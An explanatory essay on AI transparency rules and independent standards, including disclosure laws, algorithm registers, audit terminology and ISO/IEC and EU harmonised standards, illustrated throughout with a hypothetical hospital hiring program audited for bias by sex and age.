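# Transparency Frameworks and Independent Standards for AI: What They Require and What They Can Verify

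## Claims, evidence and the people who check them

Transparency frameworks and technical standards are two of the main tools governments use to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). A transparency framework is a set of rules, or a template, that determines what a company must disclose about an AI system, to whom and when. A standard is a document from a standards body that sets out requirements or methods against which others can check a product, process or organisation. Governments often add third-party checks, in which a body that neither made nor uses the system examines it. All three respond to the fact that the company that builds an AI system knows far more about it than the regulator, the customer or the people it affects.

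A software vendor might sell a hospital a program that gives each job application a score between 0 and 1, and the hospital then interviews the nurses with the highest scores. The vendor knows what data it trained the program on, which tests it ran and which had bad results. The hospital knows who applied and who got an interview. An applicant who hears nothing does not know whether the program gave her a low score, or why, or even that the hospital used a program. A regulator who suspects that older nurses are losing out starts with roughly as little information as the applicant. The vendor and the hospital hold most of the information that would settle the matter, and both may have something to lose by handing it over.

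Publication is of limited help to people checking a company's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) discusses developers of the most capable general-purpose systems, but its criticism also applies to the hiring program. Public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds outside those conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Some of the missing detail is legitimately confidential. Developers lack some of it themselves, because they cannot always foresee what a system will do when others use it, and a company in a hurry to release a product has reasons not to investigate thoroughly. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists further reasons why firms withhold information from outside checkers, including unawareness of the risks and fear that sharing too much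 will weaken security.

Other industries have the same imbalance. A car buyer cannot measure fuel economy at the dealership. American manufacturers must disclose the figure and verify it themselves, and the Environmental Protection Agency can audit it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses this arrangement as an analogy for AI. Universal agreement on what a mile per gallon is helps a great deal, though, and the fairness of a hiring program has no comparable unit.

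### The five parts of a check

A check, whether of a car or a hiring program, has five parts: a claim about the system, a criterion that defines what would make the claim true, evidence, a checker who weighs the evidence, and a consequence of the checker's conclusion. Financial auditors use a similar list. The IAASB (2021), the international board that writes auditing standards, names a three-party relationship (between the practitioner who checks, the party responsible for the information, and the users who rely on the conclusion), a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report.

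Companies usually make the claims that checkers assess, and a claim can be true but useless. Brundage and colleagues imagine a developer who claims only to have thought about safety before releasing a system. A checker could confirm that quickly, but doing so would make nobody safer. They therefore want checkers to measure companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own statements.

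Most of the difficulty in an audit lies in the criterion. An auditor needs it before starting because it determines which information to collect. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, who have audited hiring tools, ask in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) for conditions that an auditor can verify or observe and that leave no ambiguity about whether the system meets them. "The program should not disadvantage men" is too vague, so an auditor would need something like "The share of men the program puts forward should be at least four-fifths of the share of women." *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), also asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A four-fifths rule can be understandable and still leave out most of what an applicant would mean by fairness.

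An auditor can produce evidence or receive it from the vendor. In what Lam and colleagues call direct assessment, the auditor runs the program on a set of applications and records what happens. In indirect verification, the vendor does the testing and hands over the results, with records of how it got them, and the auditor judges whether the work was sound. Lam and colleagues built their own procedure on indirect verification. It is cheaper at scale, and they worry that auditors who run the tests themselves lose the distance they need to judge those tests. They concede that direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping. In a case like the hospital's, that protection seems to matter more than the auditor's distance, because the vendor's stake in the product is much larger than the auditor's stake in defending her own test.

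People most easily forget the consequence of an audit. For Lam and colleagues, an audit has to end in a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, and the public has to be able to see at least some of the result, because otherwise nobody outside can act on it. The hospital might stop using the program, a regulator might fine the vendor, or a rejected applicant might learn she has grounds for a complaint. If none of this can happen, the vendor has little reason to change anything.

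### First, second and third parties

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a joint vocabulary that sorts checks by the interest of whoever performs them (ISO/IEC, 2020). The vendor's tests of its own program are a first-party check. If the hospital tries the program on last year's applications before buying it, that is a second-party check, because the hospital has a user's interest in the result. A third-party check comes from someone independent of the vendor who has no such interest, such as a testing laboratory.

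A check by an outsider or an official body is not necessarily third-party. A consultant who works on the vendor's behalf and under its control performs a first-party check, even if the consultant belongs to another firm. A regulator can count as a second party, since it represents the interests of the people who use the product.

Other authors define these terms differently. Cen and Alur reserve "third-party auditor" for someone the audited organisation did not hire, such as a journalist or a regulator, and call an independent firm that the organisation hires an "external" auditor. Lam and colleagues allow a third-party auditor to accept a fee from the audited company if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. An accountancy firm paid by the vendor to audit the hiring program can therefore be a third party under one definition but not another. The sections below follow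 the ISO/IEC definition, which is more common in regulation and leaves open who pays. Whether payment compromises the checker is a separate question about independence.

First-party checks are useful because they come early enough for developers to fix the problems they reveal. But Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders tend not to believe these checks, partly because companies rarely disclose what their internal audits found.

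### Audit, verification and related terms

Seven terms recur in laws and standards, and writers on AI use several of them interchangeably. The hiring program example is enough to show how they differ.

*Verification* means confirming with evidence that a stated claim is true or that a system meets a stated requirement. A checker verifies the vendor's figures by confirming from last year's records that the program put forward 22% of the male applicants. *Validation* means confirming with evidence that the system does what its intended use needs. A checker validates the program by showing that the applicants it scores highly tend to become good ward nurses. The program can be useless for choosing nurses even if the vendor's figures are accurate. ISO/IEC define verification as confirming truthfulness and validation as confirming plausibility. The weaker word suits validation because validation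 can concern a future use, while verification concerns results that already exist.

An *audit* is a structured examination of evidence against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. For example, an auditor of hiring software takes a written list of requirements, collects the vendor's records and test results, and reports which requirements the software meets.

*Conformity assessment* has a broad and a narrow sense. ISO/IEC uses the term for any demonstration that something meets specified requirements, including testing, verification and certification. In product law, it means the procedure by which a maker shows that a product meets legal requirements, either through self-assessment or through an outside body. The term has this narrow sense below. The vendor carries out a conformity assessment when it follows the steps the law requires before anyone may sell hiring software.

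*Certification* is a body's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets certain requirements. An independent firm certifies the hiring program by issuing a certificate that names the standard it meets. (If the vendor issues the statement itself, ISO/IEC call it a declaration.) *Accreditation* is the approval of the certifying body. A national accreditation service (UKAS in Britain) accredits the firm by confirming that the firm is competent and impartial enough to certify hiring software. The service does not need to examine the hiring program itself.

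*Assurance* is the degree of justified confidence that a check gives in a claim. The hospital gets more assurance from an auditor who spent three months with the vendor's records and staff than from one who spent a day reading its brochure. Of the seven words, this one has the least settled meaning. The UK government uses it for the activity of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) prefers "assurance" because it calls for evaluation to be a continuing effort at improvement, and it associates "audit" with punishment after the fact. In systems and software engineering, ISO/IEC/IEEE (2019) bases the concept on a claim and the argument and evidence that support it.

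Treating assurance as a matter of degree lets us ask how much a given check provides, as accountants already do. Under IAASB standards, an auditor giving "reasonable" assurance reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion, for instance that the vendor calculated its selection figures correctly. For "limited" assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a greater risk of error, and reports only that nothing came up to suggest the figures were materially wrong, which a hurried reader could easily take for the same finding.

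Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for audits of leading AI developers. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks or months on one system and largely takes the company at its word. At the highest, several teams monitor the company continuously and assume it may be trying to deceive them. Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes but are much less likely to catch fraud. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues did not think anyone could yet carry out audits at the two higher levels.

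### What the checker can see

How much assurance a check gives depends heavily on the checker's access to the system. A checker with *black-box access* can only send inputs to the system and see its outputs. A checker with *white-box access* can also inspect its internal workings, including its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also examining every component.

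A black-box checker of the hiring program would write invented applications, change only the first name or the year of graduation, and see whether the score changed. A white-box checker could try to trace which parts of an application affected the score. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes a range of grey-box access in between, where the checker sees some of the internals, and adds *outside-the-box access*, which covers documents, code, training data and the developer's internal test results. With that access, a checker might learn that the vendor had trained the program on the hospital's own past hiring decisions, which would be hard to establish from scores alone.

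Sources define these labels differently. Brundage and colleagues include training data in white-box access, Casper and colleagues class it as "outside-the-box" access, and Cen and Alur note that white-box access typically excludes it. When an auditor reports white-box access, a reader still has to find out what the auditor saw. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing the access and methods behind it.

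### From "it is fair" to something testable

Suppose the vendor advertises its program as fair. This claim is too broad to test as it stands, so the vendor and the auditor make it more specific. They decide to compare men and women by selection rate, the share of each group that the program puts forward for interview, which is one of several possible measures of fairness. They agree that the lower rate must be at least four-fifths of the higher. They limit the claim to the 1,000 applications that the hospital received in 2025 and the version of the program that it was using at the time.

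Of the 1,000 applicants, 600 were women, and the program put forward 150 of them, or 25%. It put forward 88 of the 400 men, or 22%. The auditor divides 22 by 25 and gets 0.88, which is above 0.8, so the narrow claim is true. Anyone with the records can confirm this in a few minutes.

But suppose that 200 of the 1,000 applicants were over fifty, and that the program put forward 10 of them (5%) and 228 of the 800 younger ones (28.5%). The total is still 238 and the claim about men and women is still true, but the regulator who worried about older nurses has learned nothing from it. The claim also does not show whether the program picks good nurses, since a lottery would give men and women similar rates too. Nor does it cover what the hospital's recruiters did with the 238 names, the nurses whom the job advertisement never reached, or the version of the program that the vendor releases next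 spring.

The auditor is not at fault for narrowing the claim, since there would have been no audit otherwise, and a true statement about selection rates is useful. The problem arises when the vendor prints "independently audited for fairness" on its brochure, which repeats the broad claim and implies that the auditor supports it. Accountants call this the expectations gap, the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what the auditor set out to do. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the related mistake of examining one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole system or company. Their example of a modest audit finding includes its limits: in three weeks, with query access only, the auditors found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding does not establish that the system is safe,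 but a headline writer is likely to report it that way.

So for any framework, standard or certificate, one has to ask what the narrow claim leaves out of the broad one, and whether the people who rely on the result can find that out.

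## Transparency: what disclosure rules require and what a reader can learn from them

People need to see a vendor's claims before they can ask what those claims leave out, and disclosure rules are meant to make the claims available. Transparency here means that an organisation publishes or hands over information about an AI system. This information is the organisation's own account of the system, which may not match how the system behaves.

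People also use "transparency" to mean explainability, open release or auditability, which are different things. Explainability is the ability to give reasons for a particular output, such as why the hospital's hiring program gave one nurse a score of 0.31. A vendor can publish fifty pages about the program and still be unable to explain her score. Open release means letting anyone download a model's weights. Auditability means a checker can get the evidence needed to test a claim. A vendor that opened all its records to an accountancy firm under a confidentiality agreement would be highly auditable but would tell the public nothing.

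A downloaded model does not come with an account of the data that went into it, though open release is probably the easiest practice to mistake for transparency because it looks candid. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models (large models that other firms adapt to many uses) out of 100 for how much they disclose. Developers that release their weights did better on average, but their scores varied widely. IBM scored 95 and AI21 Labs 66, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, arguably the best-known open developers, all landed in the bottom half. Writer, which does not release its weights, scored 72.

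### Documents for the public

Most public documentation of AI models descends from the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a short document to accompany a trained model. It gives the model's developer, version and date, its intended uses, the groups and conditions across which its performance might vary, the performance measures, the training and test data, the results broken down by group, and ethical considerations and caveats. In the hospital's case, the breakdown by group would matter most, because it might show that the program put forward only 5% of applicants over fifty. Timnit Gebru and colleagues had proposed a similar document for data in 2018, the datasheet, which covers a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and labelling methods, suitable uses, distribution and maintainer.

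A system card covers a whole product, including the filters and instructions around the model. The leading developers now use them to report their tests before a release. All three documents began as voluntary practices, so companies could choose which fields to fill in. California has since made some of the disclosures in datasheets compulsory. Since January 1, 2026, its law AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post documentation of their training data, as the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) explains.

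Public bodies publish algorithm registers, which list the algorithmic tools they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020. The British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts with the public directly. Each record starts with a plain summary of what the tool does and why the department uses it. The rest covers who owns and supplied the tool, how staff use its output, how a person can appeal, what kind of model it is, how well it performs, what data it uses, and what risks the department found and what it did about them. Although it is called a standard, it is a transparency framework, because a department can complete every field for a tool that works badly.

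### Notices for the people affected

An applicant who does not know that the hospital used a program needs something simpler than a model card. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The Act set this duty to start on August 2, 2026. The Act also classes hiring programs as "high-risk". An employer that uses one to help decide about applicants will have to tell them, and a rejected applicant will be able to ask what part the program played in the decision. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, so a nurse who applied in December 2026 could not yet rely on them.

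A notice like this contains almost no information about the system. It may still help the applicant more than any other document here, because without it she would not know about the program and would have no reason to complain.

### Documentation for businesses and regulators

Under the same Act, the hospital would receive much more information than the nurse. The vendor of a high-risk system must supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and how the vendor measured it, the circumstances in which it may create risks, its performance for particular groups where appropriate, what input data it needs, how people should oversee it, and what maintenance it requires. The vendor must also keep more detailed technical documentation for the regulator, covering design choices, the source of the training data, test procedures with dated and signed reports, the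 risk management system, and the standards the vendor applied.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which are roughly the same as foundation models. Their developers must give the businesses that build on them a description of the model's tasks, architecture, size, inputs and outputs, licence and training data, along with what those businesses need to integrate it. On request, they must also give the EU's AI Office this information and details of the training process, computing power and energy consumption. Wan and colleagues date these duties from August 2025 and penalties from August 2026. The public gets a summary of the training data. A voluntary code of practice encourages developers to consider publishing more.

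Documents that reach fewer people therefore tend to contain more information. A person affected by a high-risk system receives a sentence of disclosure, while the regulator can request the test reports. There are decent reasons for this, including trade secrets, but it means that the most informative documents are useful only if a small number of officials have the time and skill to read them.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

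Two American states have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to disclose some information publicly and some confidentially. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws apply to "frontier" developers, which have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and put heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

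California requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new model. The statute, reproduced in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, lists seven fields: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A reader of a report with only these fields could learn that a model supports Portuguese and produces images, but not how well it does either. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their own safety framework. A system card that contains the required information satisfies the requirement.

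The safety framework is a separate public document in which a large developer describes how it approaches ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the measures it takes at those thresholds, the use of third parties, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from the company's own internal use of its models. The New York text, published by the New York State Senate, covers the same ten matters in slightly stronger wording, requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Under both laws a developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years.

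| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to the state | 15 days | 72 hours |
| First anonymised yearly summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The public sees less than the state does. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law. An earlier version of California's bill would have made companies publish risk assessments for models they use internally. Legislators replaced this with confidential summaries for the state's Office of Emergency Services and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to another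 analysis from the California Legislature. Large developers must still report the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but they could apparently comply by reporting that none did.

Neither law would help the older nurses, because both focus on catastrophic risk. New York's definition covers only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

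### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic attempt to count what companies publish. For the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues wrote 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources used to build a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and effects. They approached 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, and their responses raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

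The average final score was 41. IBM's 95 was the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models.

The index also shows how little a model card can disclose. Six of the 13 companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, earned no points for information about the model, such as its size and architecture, although many of them publish a model card or technical report. Twelve companies published results on what their models can do, and four published results on risks at the time of release. Only two released the code and prompts that would let an outsider repeat the capability tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a reader cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized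 answers.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 41, but the trend is hard to interpret because the assessment changed each year. Much of the rise occurred because 2024 was the first year in which companies could submit new information about themselves. In 2025 the researchers replaced or changed all but nine of the indicators, made several of them stricter, and added new companies. Half as many companies wrote their own reports as in 2024, and such reports tend to score about twice as high as those the researchers compile.

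Better evidence of a decline is that some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power. A year later neither disclosed the equivalent for its newer model. Scores also fell for seven of the nine companies assessed in both years. The decline is probably real, but seventeen points is a poor measure of its size.

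A high score also has a limited meaning, because a company earns a point by publishing a statement that is specific enough. IBM disclosed that its model cost about $10 million to build and broke the sum down into data processing, experiments and training. That is far more than most companies reveal, but IBM did not have to provide its accounts to get the point. A company can sometimes earn a point by disclosing that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

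### The entries missing from a register

A reader can see a blank field in a model card, but a register doesn't show which tools an agency never entered, so its completeness is much harder to judge.

In 2023 the New York state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City governed its use of AI between 2019 and 2022. City agencies had to report certain kinds of AI use every year, but there were no rules about the use itself. The Department of Buildings told the auditors that it had no AI policies because it did not use AI. But it let facade inspectors use AI to spot defects and did not require them to report it, according to The Forum, a local newspaper. The department's answer may well have been sincere, but it would still have misled someone worried about a faulty facade inspection.

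DiNapoli's office published a follow-up report on August 27, 2026. Smart Cities Dive reports that, as of April, the city had implemented each of the three earlier recommendations only in part. It had not finished its requirements for approving tools or its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias, and it still had no agreed definition of AI. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the auditors repeatedly criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools and for using voluntary risk assessments. The city still had no complete inventory.

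The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools, but that does not answer the criticism. If agencies listed 50 of the 60 tools they were using one year and 80 of 200 the next, the register would have grown by 60% while its coverage fell from 83% to 40%. Nobody can calculate the real percentage without a count of the tools in use that is independent of the agencies.

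Zou (2026), in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, found that 13 of roughly 100 state agencies had listed 19 programs between them in New York State's AI inventory. She compared the list with contract records and with programs that agencies had publicised elsewhere. The Department of Motor Vehicles had listed a tool for translating forms but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010. The State Police did not appear at all, although contract records show that they use Dataminr, an AI threat-monitoring service that another agency had listed. The director of the state's technology office guessed that the list was short because agencies had withheld some tools for safety or privacy reasons, which the rules allow. The published inventory carries a warning that his office had not independently validated the entries.

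Some of these gaps come from an unclear criterion. The state required agencies to list AI that "directly impacts the public", and two honest officials could disagree about whether a program that ranks permit applications meets that description. A clearer definition would help with such disagreements, but it wouldn't make an unwilling agency list its systems.

A complete register would also not show whether the tools work. New York City built an AI chatbot for its MyCity website, and the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* found that the chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. A register entry could correctly describe the chatbot's purpose, supplier and data and still give readers no reason to suspect this problem.

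### From disclosure to accountability

Supporters of disclosure rules generally reason that if a company has to publish the facts about its system, people will notice problems and someone will make the company fix them. For this to work, the information must be true and reasonably complete, readers must understand it, and at least one of them must be able to act on it.

The accuracy of a disclosure depends mostly on the company, because the people who could contradict it tend to be its own employees. Whistleblower protection is therefore more important to a disclosure law than it may appear, and SB 53 includes it, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes. The New York registers show that even public bodies, which have less to lose commercially than vendors, can fall far short of complete disclosure.

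Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise the whole chain of reasoning in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argue that an organisation can hide an important fact by publishing it among many unimportant ones, so that more disclosure leaves readers worse informed. They also argue that seeing a system is different from understanding it. Its behaviour depends on the data, the staff who use it and the institution around it, and it changes over time, so even someone with the code may not be able to predict what it will do. Transparency leaves individuals to find, read and interpret all this information, though they may have neither the time nor the training. It can also harm vulnerable people by exposing them. If the people who understand a disclosure have no power over the organisation that made it, publication achieves little and may cause cynicism.

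This last objection seems the most serious, and New York illustrates it. The state's new AI oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On November 17, about six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect, the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce it (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. New York City was supposed to have an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026, with a process for complaints from the public. By late summer, City & State had reported that the budget included six positions for the office, but had not reported that it had begun work.

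Defenders of disclosure can fairly reply that a firm can be held to its published statements even if the public never reads them. Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. A large developer also faces a penalty if it fails to follow its own published framework. Once the framework is published, abandoning a safety test could be a violation rather than an internal matter, and the Attorney General can compare the company's conduct with the document. Ananny and Crawford's worries about confused and powerless readers largely do not apply to this use of disclosure, which relies on prosecutors rather than the public to read what firms publish.

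Enforcement also depends on how specific a company's statements are. A company that promises to "consider appropriate mitigations" can hardly break that promise, so a law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to write vaguely. New York's requirement for detail may limit this. Both laws also excuse statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. Above all, an Attorney General who suspects that a statement is false needs evidence from inside the company to prove it.

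If the hiring program's vendor published its selection rates for men and women, a reader could check the four-fifths calculation. She could also confirm what the vendor claimed and when, see that it gave no figures by age, and compare the disclosure with the brochure. If the vendor later gave a court different numbers, she could catch the contradiction. But she could not confirm that the rates were true, because someone would have to check the hospital's records to do that.

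## Standards: what they specify and what a certificate against them says

A vendor that does not want to open its records can instead show the hospital a certificate from an outside firm stating that the vendor meets an international AI standard. The hospital may reasonably assume that someone competent has examined the vendor, but what they examined depends on the standard. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard that firms can be certified against, covers how a firm is run rather than the quality of its software.

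### Organisations, products and test methods

A management standard sets requirements for an organisation. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how a firm that makes or uses AI sets policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects mistakes. An assessor reads the firm's documents, interviews staff and checks whether they do what the documents describe. A certificate therefore means the firm has a working system for managing its AI.

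A product standard sets requirements for the product itself. A standard for kettles can limit how hot the handle gets, and a laboratory can boil water in a kettle and measure the handle's temperature. A standard for the hiring program might require each age group's selection rate to be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. An assessor would run the program or examine its results, and a certificate would mean that the tested version met the requirement.

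Few AI standards work like this yet. IEEE 7001, from the engineers' association IEEE, comes fairly close. It defines levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for different groups such as users and accident investigators. At the lower levels, the developer supplies explanatory material. At a higher level, a user can ask the system why it has just done something and get an answer, and an assessor can test this. But the people who specify the system choose the level, so a vendor that claims to follow IEEE 7001 has told the hospital very little until it names the level.

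A test-method standard describes how to measure something. Two laboratories that use it on the same program should get about the same number, but it does not set which number is good enough. ISO and IEC have published several such documents on bias, including ISO/IEC TR 24027, which describes ways to measure it, and ISO/IEC TS 12791, which covers ways to reduce it in programs that classify or score. "TR" stands for technical report, which contains no requirements, so nobody can certify anything against it. IEEE 7003, on algorithmic bias, is partly a management standard. The developer keeps a "bias profile" that records whom the system affects, how well the data represent them and what the developer decided about any differences it found. An assessor could find the profile complete even if the developer had decided to accept a large difference.

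The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is a voluntary guide that resembles a management standard. It groups a firm's work on risk under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. One recommended outcome is that the firm evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results, but the framework does not specify which test to use or what result to reach. NIST does not certify anyone against it. A vendor that advertises its "alignment with NIST" is usually giving its own assessment of how well it has followed the framework's general advice.

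### How a certified firm can sell a bad model

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a firm decides which of its activities the management system covers, writes an AI policy and sets objectives. It assesses the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people and society. It compares its safeguards with a list in the standard's annex and justifies any that it leaves out. It then audits itself, has its managers review the results, and corrects what went wrong. The certifier examines all this before issuing the certificate, does a smaller check each year, and repeats the full audit after three years.

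Suppose the hiring vendor's policy is to compare selection rates by sex and age before each release and to send any impact ratio below 0.8 to a risk committee. The new version puts forward 5% of applicants over fifty and 28.5% of younger ones, a ratio of about 0.18. The committee notes that the hospital's recruiters make the final decision, accepts the risk for now and schedules a fix for next year. The auditor finds that staff ran the test, reported the result to the right people, recorded the decision and gave the fix a date and an owner. Because the vendor did everything its own system required, she may well have no failure to report, and the certificate stays valid even though the program still rejects 95% of the older nurses.

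A stricter auditor might object that the committee's reason was too weak for a harm of this size. She would have some basis for this, since ISO/IEC 42001 requires firms to consider the effects on people. But she could not point to a limit in the standard that the vendor had broken, because the vendor chose the figure of 0.8 itself and could have chosen 0.5.

The auditor might also never examine this model, because management audits rely on samples. If the vendor has 12 models and she checks the files of three chosen at random, she has a 75% chance of missing any particular one. The vendor can also leave a product line out of the certificate's scope, which the hospital would discover only by reading the scope statement.

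The certificate still has some value. A vendor that never tested its program, or tested it and lost the results, would probably have trouble getting one. The vendor also has to keep records that a regulator or a later auditor would want. But the certificate only means that the firm has an orderly procedure for finding and handling problems with its AI, while customers are likely to think it means the AI is trustworthy. The general rules for certifiers try to prevent this misunderstanding by forbidding firms to put a management-system mark on a product, or to use it in any way that suggests the product was certified. A logo on the vendor's website near the words "fair, accurate hiring" may still give customers much the same impression.

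### Checking the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is a standard for the bodies that issue these certificates. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which covers matters such as impartiality, the audit cycle and the handling of complaints. The additions include what auditors must know about AI and how to work out how much time an audit needs. Without the rules on time, a certifier could undercut its competitors by doing audits that are too short.

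An accreditation body such as UKAS can use both documents to judge a certifier. This gives the hospital more reason to believe the certificate, but the certificate concerns only the vendor's management. UKAS examines the certifier, the certifier examines the vendor's procedures, and the vendor examines the program. All three could do their jobs properly without anyone outside the vendor having scored any applications.

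### How a European standard gets legal force

EU law does not require vendors to follow ISO/IEC 42001 or a harmonised standard, but a harmonised standard offers a legal benefit that makes it much more attractive to follow.

The process starts with a legal requirement, which is usually general. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the technical detail to standards. The European Commission traced this division of labour back to 1985 in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission then sends a formal request for standards to one or more recognised European standards bodies. It sent one for AI in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries.

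CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Seven Commission officials follow the work as observers, explaining the law and pointing out problems, but they do not vote or write the text. When a draft is ready, it goes to a public enquiry. Any interested party in a member country can comment, even without belonging to a national standards body (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). Normally the national bodies then vote on the final text, and CEN and CENELEC publish it.

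A standard published by CEN and CENELEC gains legal effect only after the Commission confirms that it satisfies the Act and the Commission's own request, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows the standard has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning regulators must presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company that takes another route has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy is and persuade the regulator that it has achieved it. The presumption does not depend on a certificate, so it helps vendors that assess themselves as well as those that must use an outside assessor.

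The presumption applies only to what the standard covers, which limits it a good deal. The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, concerns the quality management system that Article 17 requires of companies that supply high-risk AI. A vendor that follows it gets a presumption that its management system is adequate, but none about the program's accuracy or training data. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) declares that the standard "changes everything". According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer group ANEC, which helped to write the standard, expects stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. ANEC may be right, but the improvement would have to come indirectly, from firms building better systems because they manage their work better.

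An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough to satisfy Article 17. The Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable for that purpose because its concept of risk and its overall objective differ from the Act's. ISO management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about whether an organisation will meet its objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If the hiring program rejects older nurses and nobody is likely to find out, the vendor faces little risk despite the serious harm to the nurses.

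### The missing standards and the delay

The Commission's first request set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. Two months before that deadline, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission issued a new request in June 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new deadline as August 2025, but JTC 21 slides posted by the Council of the EU give August 2026. Most of the standards were late whichever date is correct.

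The high-risk rules were meant to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start them only once standards or other compliance tools were available, with a final date in case these never came. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that small-business groups supported this condition because their members could not comply without standards and guidance. Telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards were in place. The technology industry group CCIA Europe preferred fixed dates, and the consumer organisation BEUC worried about any delay.

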